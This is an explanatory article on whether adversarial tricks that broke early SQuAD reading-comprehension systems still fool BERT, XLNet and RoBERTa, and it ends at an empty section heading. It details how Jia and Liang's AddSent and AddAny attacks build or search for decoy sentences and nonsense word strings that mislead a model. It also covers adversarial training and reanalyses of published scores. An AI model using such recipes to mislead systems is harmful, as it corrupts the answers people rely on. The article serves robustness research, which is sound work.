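# Do the failures of early reading-comprehension systems persist in pretrained transformers?

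## What were the early reading systems, and what did BERT and XLNet change?

In language-processing research, reading comprehension is the task of answering a question from a given passage. In one widely studied form, the answer is a stretch of the passage, and the system marks where it starts and ends. Neural networks improved quickly at this during 2016, but simple tricks soon made them fail. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) cut the average score of sixteen published systems from 75 to 36 out of 100 by adding a misleading sentence to the passages.

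Those sixteen systems predate the pretrained transformer, a large network that developers train on large amounts of unlabelled text and then adapt to a particular task. Google researchers published BERT, the best-known example, in October 2018; XLNet and RoBERTa followed in 2019. A failure of an early system *carries over* if the newer model makes the same kind of error on the same kind of input, to a measured degree. The designs of the two generations show why failures might or might not have carried over, but they don't settle which happened.

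### SQuAD and its two scores

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which both generations of systems share. They gave crowdworkers paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and asked them to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. They asked workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting on the website to keep them from reusing the paragraph's phrasing. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity", and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" has the answer "gravity". In version 1.1, which Jia and Liang attacked, the passage always contains an answer. The later version 2.0 adds questions that the passage doesn't answer.

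Two scores measure how well a system does. *Exact match* is the share of predicted answers that equal a reference answer. *F1* gives partial credit for overlapping words. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a system predicts "monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. For F1, the prediction has two words, both of which occur in the reference, so precision is 2/2. Without its article the reference has four words, and the prediction covers two of them, so recall is 2/4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

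$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

Most questions in the development and test portions have at least three reference answers from different workers. The scorer compares the prediction with each reference, keeps the best F1, and averages these scores over all questions. If another worker had marked only "monsoon trough", the same prediction would have earned full marks on both scores.

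People often disagree in this way. When Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one worker's answer as the prediction and the rest as references, human performance on the test set was 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, measured human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7 and compared it with the SQuAD team's figure of 90.5 for the development set. Human scores vary with the method used to measure them, so whether a system is "better than humans on SQuAD" can depend on which score it is compared with.

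### How an early system finds an answer

BiDAF (Bi-Directional Attention Flow) is a good example of the early systems. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues presented it in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016). It uses six layers to get from the text to an answer.

1. The system turns every word of the question and the passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Part of the vector comes from GloVe, a ready-made table that assigns each word one fixed vector whatever its surroundings. A small network that processes the word's letters supplies the rest.
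2. A recurrent network (an LSTM, which processes text one word at a time and carries a running summary along) passes over the question and the passage in both directions. After this step the vector for "falls" depends on the words around it.
3. An attention layer computes a similarity score for every pair of passage word and question word. It attaches to each passage word a weighted blend of the question words most similar to it. It also blends the passage words that best match some question word, and attaches that blend everywhere. In the example, one would hope for a high score between "falls" in the passage and "fall" in the question.
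4. Further recurrent layers process the combined vectors and let passage words influence one another in light of the question.
5. The output layer assigns each passage word a probability of being the start of the answer and another of being its end. BiDAF returns the span for which the product of the two probabilities is largest, provided the end doesn't precede the start.

Training adjusts the network to give higher probability to the true start and end positions in the SQuAD examples. The system learns about questions only from this training. GloVe is the only component that the network doesn't learn from SQuAD, and when Seo and colleagues removed it, F1 on the development set fell from 77.3 to 66.8.

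Other early systems change the middle of this pipeline. Match-LSTM, from Wang and Jiang's *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016), goes through the passage word by word and at each step compares the current word with a weighted blend of the question. *ReasoNet* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that goes over the material several times and learns when to stop.

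### Pretraining and fine-tuning

BiDAF has about 2.6 million adjustable parameters and starts untrained except for its GloVe word vectors. The larger version of BERT has 340 million parameters and is trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia before any training on SQuAD. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) divided training into two stages. *Pretraining* uses unlabelled text, and *fine-tuning* then continues training the same network on labelled examples of one task.

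The network is a transformer, which has no recurrent part. At each layer, self-attention updates every word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of all words in the input, so distant words can affect each other directly.

BERT's pretraining procedure picks 15% of the word pieces in a text at random, replaces most of them with a blank symbol, and trains the network to recover the originals from the context on both sides. Of the chosen pieces, 10% become a random word and 10% stay as they are, because the blank symbol never occurs in later use. The procedure also trains the network to judge whether one stretch of text followed another in its source.

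For SQuAD, Devlin and colleagues joined question and passage into a single sequence. The comparison between the two, which BiDAF confines to one layer, thus takes place in every layer of BERT. Fine-tuning introduces just two new vectors, $S$ for the start of the answer and $E$ for the end. If $T_i$ is the network's final vector for word $i$, the probability that the answer starts there is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

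and $E$ gives the end position by the same formula. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network along with these two vectors, and it is cheap: about half an hour on one of Google's specialised processors was enough for an F1 of 91.0 on the development set.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) objected in *XLNet* that BERT predicts its hidden words independently of one another. If "New" and "York" are hidden in "New York is a city", BERT predicts each from "is a city" alone. XLNet predicts words one after another in a randomly drawn order, so if "New" comes before "York" in that order, XLNet can use "New" to predict "York". BERT in effect scores the pair as $P(\text{New} \mid c) \times P(\text{York} \mid c)$, where $c$ is the visible words, and XLNet scores it as $P(\text{New} \mid c) \times P(\text{York} \mid c, \text{New})$.

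XLNet varies only the order in which it predicts words, and the network still receives each word's true position in the sentence. Trained on the same text as BERT with a nearly identical recipe, it reached 94.0 F1 on SQuAD, against 92.8 for the best of three BERT variants.

RoBERTa, by contrast, keeps BERT's design but improves its training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". They dropped the side task about consecutive text, chose new words to blank out each time a passage was reused, used much larger batches, and increased the training text from 16 to 160 gigabytes. The other changes improved SQuAD scores more than the extra text did. On roughly BERT's original data, they raised F1 from 90.9 to 93.6, while ten times the text plus longer training added only one more point.

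The table gives development-set scores for single models without extra question-answering data. The three transformer rows follow the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

| System | Parameters | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 2.6 million | 67.7 | 77.3 |
| BERT (large) | 340 million | 84.1 | 90.9 |
| XLNet (large) | similar to BERT | 89.0 | 94.5 |
| RoBERTa | 355 million | 88.9 | 94.6 |

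These models differ in several ways, so if XLNet answers correctly where a trick makes BERT fail, the reason might be its prediction order or the larger body of text it was trained on.

### What stayed the same

BERT and BiDAF learned to answer questions from the same SQuAD examples. Both models predict the probability that an answer starts or ends at each position, and training rewards them for putting probability on the positions the crowdworkers marked. They also choose the final answer in equivalent ways. BERT adds the start and end scores while BiDAF multiplies the start and end probabilities, but given the same scores, both rules select the same span. Some BERT entries also trained on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset, but Devlin and colleagues put its contribution at 0.1 to 0.4 points of F1.

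A system can do well on SQuAD for poor reasons. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a simple statistical model that relied on features such as shared words and grammatical links between question and passage. It found the correct sentence 79.3% of the time, though it often marked the wrong words within that sentence. A network that learned little more than to look near the words of the question would therefore do much of what training rewards. BERT could learn this shortcut during fine-tuning, just as BiDAF could during training. But BERT might not need it, because pretraining gives it knowledge of words and sentences that a small network could hardly learn from SQuAD alone. High scores on ordinary SQuAD questions don't show whether BERT relies on the shortcut.

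### Terms for the failures

Several of the tests come from a related task, *natural language inference*, in which a system must decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Bowman and colleagues released a collection of such pairs with *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). In one pair, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock, and the hypothesis, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", follows from it. Match-LSTM was first developed for this task.

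A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data without the skill the task is meant to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The word "not" is a standard example. Crowdworkers asked to write a contradiction often negated something ("A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks"), so "not" in the hypothesis suggests contradiction whatever the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier that performed well without the premise. The cue persists because it is in the dataset. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest signs of contradiction for a model without premises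 were again "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

Researchers test for shortcuts with a *challenge set*, a test set designed to probe one suspected weakness rather than to represent ordinary inputs. For example, Naik and colleagues (2018) appended "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. This doesn't change how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so a system that changes its answer has reacted to the added negation.

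Jia and Liang distinguished two opposite weaknesses. *Overstability* means giving the same answer after a change that alters the meaning, as when a system treats "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as if it reported where Tesla moved in 1880. *Oversensitivity* means changing the answer after a change that preserves the meaning, as when a system answers "What causes precipitation to fall?" correctly but "What makes precipitation fall?" incorrectly. One system can have both, and a test for one does not detect the other.

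### Timeline, 2016 to 2019

Researchers found many of the best-known failures before BERT existed, including those involving added sentences and missing premises. Belinkov and Bisk (2018) also tested systems for another language task on input with several kinds of noise. Follow-up on the new models was slow. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, tested whether transformers had "the same flaws as their predecessors". They could point to only three earlier papers with similar aims, by Hsieh and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Niven and Kao, all from 2019 and all on BERT rather than XLNet or RoBERTa.

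| Date | Systems and data | Papers on failures |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | SQuAD | |
| August to November 2016 | Match-LSTM, ReasoNet, BiDAF | |
| July 2017 | | Jia and Liang: added sentences mislead all sixteen systems |
| March 2018 | | *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*: a classifier does well without the premise |
| 2018 | | Naik and colleagues: stress tests for natural language inference; Belinkov and Bisk: noisy input |
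| October 2018 | BERT | |
| June 2019 | XLNet | |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | |
| 2019 | | Hsieh and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, Niven and Kao: early tests of BERT |

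## What did the 2017 test with added sentences find?

Jia and Liang presented their test at a conference in Copenhagen in September 2017. They took the idea from image recognition, where noise too faint for people to notice can make a network misclassify a picture, even though the correct label hasn't changed. Text has no equivalent of invisible noise. Changing one word of a passage can change the right answer, and software that rewords sentences often changes their meaning.

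Jia and Liang therefore left the passage and the question alone and added a new sentence to the end of the passage. As long as the new sentence doesn't contradict the original answer, that answer remains correct. They avoided the middle of the passage because an insertion there could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. A system's score is then its average F1 on the lengthened passages:

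$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} F_1\big(f(p+s,\, q),\ a\big)$$

Here $f$ is the system, $D$ is the set of test questions, $p$, $q$ and $a$ are the passage, question and answer, and $s$ is the added sentence. The four versions of the test differ in how they choose $s$.

### AddSent and AddOneSent

AddSent, the main version, builds a sentence that resembles the question but is about something else. One SQuAD question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

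1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in GloVe. "Domestic" becomes "foreign" and "ABC" becomes "NBC".
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang had sorted answers into 26 types and written one fake answer for each. The real answer here is a proper noun that the software didn't recognise as a person, place or organisation, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
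3. About 50 handwritten grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers independently correct the statement's grammar. Three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

This leaves up to five approved sentences. AddSent tries each one on the system under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If step 1 finds no word to change, or the crowdworkers reject every sentence, the question goes into the test unchanged.

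AddOneSent uses one of AddSent's approved sentences, chosen at random, so every system gets the same added sentence for a given question. With AddSent, two systems may get different ones.

### AddAny and AddCommon

AddAny searches for any ten words, grammatical or not, that mislead a particular system. It starts with random common English words, such as "heavy industry art countries applied design theory even medical process". It then goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that misleads the system most.

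AddAny measures damage by the F1 score the system would get on average if it drew its answer at random according to the probabilities it assigns to all possible answers. This average changes slightly with almost every word, so it shows whether the search is making progress, whereas the F1 of the system's single best answer would often stay flat and then jump. The search stops once the best answer shares no word with the correct one. If that hasn't happened after three rounds, AddAny adds four more random sequences and searches for another three rounds.

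For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", the search produced "what 30 city 1880 what move city city medical move". An ensemble of BiDAF models (several trained copies whose predictions are combined) then answered "medical" instead of "Prague".

AddCommon runs the same search without adding the question's words to the candidates, and it can still find nonsense that makes a model answer wrongly. In an example from Jia and Liang's conference slides, the question is what type of markets a certain type of dwelling is below, and the ensemble answered "dark business", a phrase from the added string of unrelated words.

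| Test | Added text | Access to the system |
|---|---|---|
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, chosen at random | None |
| AddSent | The most damaging of up to five approved sentences | Its answer to each version |
| AddAny | Ten words, common or from the question | Probabilities for all answers, over up to thousands of queries |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | As for AddAny |

All four can be run without access to the network's internals. Attacks on image classifiers, by contrast, commonly use the network's gradients, which measure how each small change to the input would affect the output.

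### Sixteen systems and their scores

Jia and Liang sampled 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set because the SQuAD team keeps the test set private. They designed the tests using four systems, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, then ran AddSent and AddOneSent on twelve more published systems with public code. If the tests had exploited some quirk of BiDAF or Match-LSTM, the other twelve should have scored better than the first four.

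Average F1 across all sixteen systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent. On the four original systems, AddAny reduced the average to 6.7 and AddCommon reduced it to 46.1. The table shows a selection of the results.

| | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddAny | AddCommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 | | |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 | 2.7 | 52.6 |
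| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 | | |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 | 4.8 | 41.7 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 29.4 | 41.8 | 11.7 | 51.0 |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 | 7.6 | 38.9 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 | | |
| Humans | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 | | |

Systems that scored higher on the original questions did not reliably score higher on the adversarial ones. Combining several BiDAF models raised the score by 4.5 points on the original questions but did not improve it on AddSent. ReasoNet's ensemble had the highest original score of the sixteen systems, but the Mnemonic Reader, whose original score was middling for the group, beat it by about 7 points on AddSent.

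Jia and Liang suspected that the Mnemonic Reader owed this to a layer that compares parts of the passage with one another. Such a layer might help the system gather all the evidence for the true answer and so prefer it to the fake one. They didn't test this hypothesis, for example by removing the layer. Transformers make such comparisons in every layer through self-attention, so if the hypothesis is right, they should resist added sentences better too.

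The AddSent averages probably understate how much the added sentences lower scores, because they include questions that AddSent left unaltered. The Hugging Face page for the released test sets, *squad_adversarial*, lists 1,787 entries for AddOneSent and marks altered entries with a longer identifier. If the file contains all 1,000 sampled questions in their original form, then 787 of them also have an altered copy and 213 never received a misleading sentence. If someone reruns the test on a newer model, a plain average over all 1,787 entries would give the unaltered entries far more weight than the 2017 scores did and make the model look more robust than it is.

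### Why AddOneSent is the fairer comparison with people

Jia and Liang gave each original and each lengthened passage to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. The human score fell by 13.1 points on AddSent, mostly because of the way AddSent picks its sentences rather than a milder form of the systems' weakness.

AddSent takes the worst result over up to five versions of a passage, so it counts people's occasional slips even when they have nothing to do with the added sentence. A trained system doesn't vary in this way, because it gives the same answer every time it gets the same passage and question. If a group of three workers gets a question wrong 5% of the time regardless of the added sentence, the chance that at least one of five such groups gets it wrong is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. The human score would therefore drop steeply even if the five passages were identical.

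AddOneSent has only one version per question, so it doesn't give people extra chances to slip. On AddOneSent people lost 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems lost about 29 on average. When people answered an original question correctly and then missed it on AddSent, they chose words from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time, which also suggests that most of these errors were ordinary slips.

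Jia and Liang also checked whether the added sentences contradicted the correct answers. They read 100 cases in which AddSent had made the BiDAF ensemble fail and found one contradiction, which arose because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven other sentences had small grammatical errors. AddAny has no step that guards against contradictions, but they found none in 100 of its cases.

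### Where the wrong answers came from

To study errors that the added text caused, Jia and Liang looked only at questions that a system had originally answered exactly right. In 96.6% of the failures on AddSent, the four main systems took their answer from the added sentence, so general confusion over a longer passage doesn't explain most of these errors.

One question from the slides is "The number of new Huguenot colonists declined after what year?" The passage mentions arrivals "as late as 1700" and continues, "thereafter, the numbers declined". The added sentence is "The number of old Acadian colonists declined after the year of 1675." With it, the BiDAF ensemble changed its answer from 1700 to 1675. The added sentence is much closer to the question's wording than the true one, but it is about different people.

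One pattern in the successes suggests that such overlap matters in general. Systems resisted the added sentence more often when the original passage contained an exact phrase from the question. For the BiDAF ensemble, the question shared four consecutive words with the original passage in 41.5% of the successes and 21.0% of the failures. In those cases, the true sentence could resemble the question closely, as the decoy did.

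Systems also did better on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the BiDAF ensemble's successes and only 11.8% of its failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question. In a short question, a single replacement can remove most of the resemblance between the decoy and the question, but in a long one many words stay the same, so the decoy still looks relevant. We would expect both patterns from a system that looks for the passage words that best match the question. They are only correlations, though, because Jia and Liang didn't vary the overlap while holding everything else fixed.

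The kind of replacement may also matter. In 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble, 75 added sentences had a changed name, 33 an antonym and 17 a changed number or date; some had more than one. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, pointed out that word vectors such as GloVe come from the contexts in which words occur, and so don't encode that two words are opposites. "Domestic" and "foreign", for example, occur in similar contexts, so a network that starts from such vectors gets little help in telling them apart.

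### Sentences that fool one system often fool another

Jia and Liang tested whether sentences built to mislead one system also mislead others. They built AddSent and AddAny items against each of their four main systems and ran the other three on them. A sentence that misleads several systems probably exploits something they have in common.

AddSent items transferred well between systems. The single BiDAF model scored 40.3 F1 on items chosen to fool the single Match-LSTM, compared with 34.3 on items chosen to fool BiDAF itself and 45.7 on AddOneSent's random sentences. A sentence that worked against one system was therefore more likely than a random one to work against another.

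AddAny items transferred poorly between models. The nonsense that reduced the single Match-LSTM to 7.6 left the Match-LSTM ensemble at 54.1 and the single BiDAF at 57.1. The nonsense built for the BiDAF ensemble transferred best, reducing the single BiDAF to 25.0. Long searches apparently find oddities of one trained network that even an ensemble of the same design only partly shares.

The very low AddAny scores are therefore weak evidence of how another network would handle the same word strings. A fair rerun of AddAny on BERT would have to search for new strings against BERT. AddSent's sentences are more likely to expose a weakness that different networks share, though the transfer experiment covered only two designs, both recurrent and both trained on SQuAD.

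### Training on misleading sentences

An obvious remedy is to train a system on misleading sentences. To generate these, Jia and Liang ran only steps 1 to 3 of AddSent, because paying crowdworkers to edit a sentence for every training question would have cost too much. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original examples plus the unedited sentences, and another on the original examples alone.

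The extra training raised F1 on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4 and lowered it by less than a point on ordinary questions. Jia and Liang then moved the misleading sentence to the start of the passage and used new fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" where AddSent had used "Jeff Dean". On this version, AddSentMod, the retrained model scored 39.2, barely above the 34.3 of the model without the extra training. They concluded that the retrained model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject AddSent's stock answers. A model can do well on AddSent this way without comparing the added sentence's meaning with the question.

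AddSentMod changes both the position of the added sentence and the fake answers, so it can't separate the two habits. Wang and Bansal separated them using a stronger model related to BiDAF. The model also used ELMo, which supplies word vectors from a network pretrained on unlabelled text. Before any special training, its score still fell from 84.65 to 42.45 on AddSent. Wang and Bansal then trained the model on data in which 20% of the examples were misleading.

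| Training data | Original | AddSent | Sentence at the start | Start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent examples | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 46.85 |
| With varied examples | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 77.06 |

The model trained on AddSent examples relied mainly on position to recognize the misleading sentence. Moving the sentence to the start lowered the model's score by almost 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5. A model trained with the misleading sentence always at the start had the reverse problem, scoring 79.81 when the test put it there and 60.22 when it came at the end.

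The last row of the table shows Wang and Bansal's remedy, which was to insert each sentence at a random place and draw its fake answer from real SQuAD answers of the same type. With neither cue available, the model reached about 77 F1 on every version. So the earlier failure came partly from the monotonous training examples, and a network of this generation could learn to resist the added sentences. But the sentences in every version still followed AddSent's recipe, so the result doesn't show that the model would resist other kinds of misleading text.

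In his doctoral thesis, *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, Jia (2020) drew a stricter lesson from the original retraining result. A developer who knows how the misleading sentences will be made can reach a high score by training on them, without fixing the wider weakness. For a newer model, a high AddSent score is therefore better evidence of careful reading if the model never trained on such sentences.

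### What the paper claimed about existing systems

Jia and Liang claimed that no published open-source model was robust to the added sentences. They wrote throughout about "existing" models and released their code in the hope that others would build better ones. They could test only systems with public code, so even in 2017 their sample left out some of the best. The Interactive AoA Reader (85.3 F1) and r-net (84.7 F1) topped the SQuAD ranking in their slides, but neither was among the sixteen models they tested.

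The experiments also did not identify the cause of the failure, which one would need to know to predict how a different kind of network would behave. One possible cause is the training data. Jia later argued that SQuAD encourages the mistake because every question has an answer in its passage. A system needs only to find the words in the passage that seem most related to the question, and never has to check whether the passage supports them as an answer. Wang and Bansal also blamed the data, because the correct answer usually appears in a sentence worded like the question.

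BERT learned from the same data as the sixteen systems, but their results could not show how much difference its pretraining would make. When Jia ran AddSent on an ensemble of BERT models for his thesis, F1 fell from 91.5 to 61.1.

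## Were BERT and XLNet still misled by added sentences?

Added sentences still misled BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, but less often than they misled the systems of 2017. The size of the improvement is harder to judge because researchers who reran AddSent and AddOneSent averaged their results in different ways, and some reported exact match instead of F1. These choices can shift a score by ten points or more.

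### Had the errors halved by 2019?

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) compared BERT and XLNet with ReasoNet, which had the best ordinary SQuAD score of Jia and Liang's sixteen systems. He concluded that progress through 2019 "had already cut error rates in half". ReasoNet's scores come from the 2017 test, while the BERT and XLNet scores come from *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, in which Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the smaller "base" version of each model ten times and averaged the results.

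| System | SQuAD (F1) | AddSent (F1) | AddOneSent (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 39.4 | 49.8 |
| BERT (base) | 87.2 | 63.7 | 72.3 |
| XLNet (base) | 89.3 | 69.2 | 77.2 |

On AddSent, XLNet fell 31 points short of a perfect score and ReasoNet fell 61 points short, so errors seem to have roughly halved. But the two systems were probably not scored the same way.

The 2017 scores count each of the 1,000 questions once, but the released files hold 3,560 entries for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) reran the test on later models and confirmed that 1,000 entries in each file are the original questions with nothing added. That leaves 2,560 AddSent entries and 787 AddOneSent entries with a misleading sentence.

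Zhou, Nie and colleagues list 3,560 questions for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent, but don't explain how they combined the answers into a score. If they took a plain average, unaltered questions made up 28% of their AddSent score and 56% of their AddOneSent score. In 2017 the share was 21% for both.

We can check this guess against their numbers. Suppose BERT answers the 1,000 unaltered questions as well as it answers SQuAD questions in general. Its average score $x$ on the altered AddSent entries then follows from

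$$\frac{1000 \times 87.2 + 2560\,x}{3560} = 63.7$$

which gives $x \approx 54$. The same calculation for AddOneSent gives 53. For XLNet the two results are 61 and 62. Under a plain average the two files should agree like this, because AddOneSent's sentences are a random selection from AddSent's. If Zhou, Nie and colleagues had kept only the worst sentence for each question, we would expect AddSent to come out clearly lower.

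On the 2017 scale, where 787 of the 1,000 questions have an added sentence, BERT's AddOneSent score would be about 61 and XLNet's about 68, compared with ReasoNet's 50. BERT would make roughly a fifth fewer errors than ReasoNet, and XLNet a third fewer. The AddSent scores can't be converted this way because the worst case can't be calculated from an average.

A plain average also gives more weight to questions with several approved sentences. One question asks how the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, could avoid political problems. It appears once with "It was suggested that the PANEL avoid nonpolitical problems" and again with a nearly identical sentence ending in "by learning". In 2017 these would have counted as one question.

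The larger version of BERT did better. In *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019), Yang, Cui and colleagues reported that BERT-large had an F1 of 91.4 on SQuAD, 61.0 on AddSent and 71.1 on AddOneSent. They don't state their scoring either, but they probably followed the 2017 method. Their AddSent score is slightly below the 61.1 that Jia found for his ensemble of the smaller BERT, which would be odd if both used the same scoring. If they did follow the 2017 method, BERT-large was a large improvement on ReasoNet, with 36% fewer errors on AddSent and 42% fewer on AddOneSent.

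### Sentences chosen against each model

Aspillaga and colleagues came closer to repeating the whole 2017 experiment. They fine-tuned the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on SQuAD examples without misleading sentences. For AddSent, they kept the most damaging sentence for each question, as Jia and Liang had done. They also picked new sentences that were most damaging to each transformer, then tested every model on the sentences picked for the others.

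Their scores are exact match, so they look lower than the F1 scores above.

| Added sentence | Match-LSTM | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 82.5 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Random (AddOneSent) | 30.0 | 64.6 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| Worst for Match-LSTM | 24.8 | 62.8 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Worst for BiDAF | 25.7 | 62.3 | 64.4 | 67.7 |
| Worst for BERT | 26.9 | 55.9 | 62.8 | 66.0 |
| Worst for XLNet | 27.1 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 66.6 |
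| Worst for RoBERTa | 27.6 | 60.9 | 63.2 | 61.5 |

All three transformers lost fewer points than Match-LSTM, even though they started with higher scores. Adding a random sentence lowered Match-LSTM's score by about 31 points and the transformers' scores by 15 to 18. With the sentences that hurt each model most, Match-LSTM lost 36 points and the transformers lost 24 to 27.

The table leaves out the paper's column for BiDAF. Its scores of 75.5, 34.3 and 45.7 are the same F1 scores that Jia and Liang published, whereas the other columns hold exact-match scores. BiDAF's exact-match score on ordinary questions was 67.7. Aspillaga and colleagues used the F1 scores when they put the early systems' relative loss at 39.5% or more on AddOneSent and 54.6% or more on AddSent. Match-LSTM is therefore the only early system in their paper that we can compare directly with the transformers.

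In BERT's column, a random approved sentence lowers the score from 82.5 to 64.6. The sentences worst for BiDAF lower it slightly further, to 62.3, and those worst for BERT itself lower it to 55.9. So about two thirds of BERT's total loss occurs even when the added sentence isn't chosen to hurt it. AddSent's basic method, adding a sentence that resembles the question but is about something else, works on BERT as it did on BiDAF.

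However, the sentences that most mislead BiDAF are a poor guide to those that most mislead BERT. BiDAF's worst sentences lower Match-LSTM's score by 4.3 points more than a random sentence does, almost as much as the 5.2 points for Match-LSTM's own worst sentences. For BERT, the figures are 2.3 and 8.7. The two early systems tended to fail on the same sentences, while BERT often failed on different sentences of the same kind. Testing a new model only on the sentences that hurt BiDAF most in 2017 will therefore look like a worst-case test but understate the real worst case, by more than six points for BERT.

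The transformers share only some of their weak points. The added sentences that hurt RoBERTa most lower BERT's score to 60.9, only 1.4 points below its score with the sentences that hurt BiDAF most. Finding a model's worst case therefore requires selecting sentences for that specific model, even among models with similar designs.

Aspillaga and colleagues observed that the models with better scores on ordinary questions were also more robust, and they called this hopeful. Their AddOneSent results do follow that order. On AddSent, though, RoBERTa and XLNet are tied, and the system that comes closest to BERT elsewhere breaks the pattern. Yang, Cui and colleagues compared BERT-large with two systems from 2018 that weren't built on BERT:

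| System | SQuAD (F1) | AddSent (F1) | AddOneSent (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced Mnemonic Reader | 86.6 | 58.5 | 67.0 |
| KAR | 83.5 | 60.1 | 72.3 |
| BERT (large) | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |

KAR scored almost eight points below BERT on ordinary questions but matched it on AddSent and slightly beat it on AddOneSent. KAR draws on WordNet, which AddSent also uses to find antonyms, so it had explicit information about some of the word swaps in the test. This may have slightly inflated its score. Still, KAR and BERT both scored well above the best systems of 2017, so pretraining on the scale of BERT wasn't the only way to become more resistant to added sentences.

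### Why the nonsense strings nearly stopped working

In 2017, AddAny's strings lowered BiDAF's F1 to below 5. Aspillaga and colleagues tested the transformers on AddAny and AddCommon strings that had been built to mislead Match-LSTM or BiDAF. The table below shows exact match on the strings built to mislead BiDAF, which is not one of the four models listed.

| Added string | Match-LSTM | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
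|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 82.5 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| AddAny, against single BiDAF | 43.8 | 72.2 | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| AddAny, against BiDAF ensemble | 34.7 | 68.8 | 79.1 | 76.3 |
| AddCommon, against single BiDAF | 56.7 | 80.9 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| AddCommon, against BiDAF ensemble | 52.8 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 83.2 |

Much of the apparent recovery comes from the choice of strings. AddAny chooses words to mislead one particular network, and in 2017 those words already transferred poorly to others. Aspillaga and colleagues also described the strings as very model-specific. This experiment didn't include a search against BERT, XLNet or RoBERTa, so the high scores can't show whether other strings would reduce BERT's score to single digits.

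The comparison with Match-LSTM is more informative, because the strings built against the BiDAF ensemble were not fitted to any of the four models. These strings lowered Match-LSTM's score by 26 points, BERT's by 14, RoBERTa's by about 10 and XLNet's by 6, so the transformers were less disturbed by text fitted to another network.

AddAny still lowered BERT's score by up to 14 points, while AddCommon lowered it by less than 3. The question words in AddAny's strings might explain the difference, since they could mislead any model that relies on word overlap with the question. But AddCommon was also the weaker attack on the systems it targeted, so the difference doesn't show that the question words are the cause.

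### A less favourable result for BERT

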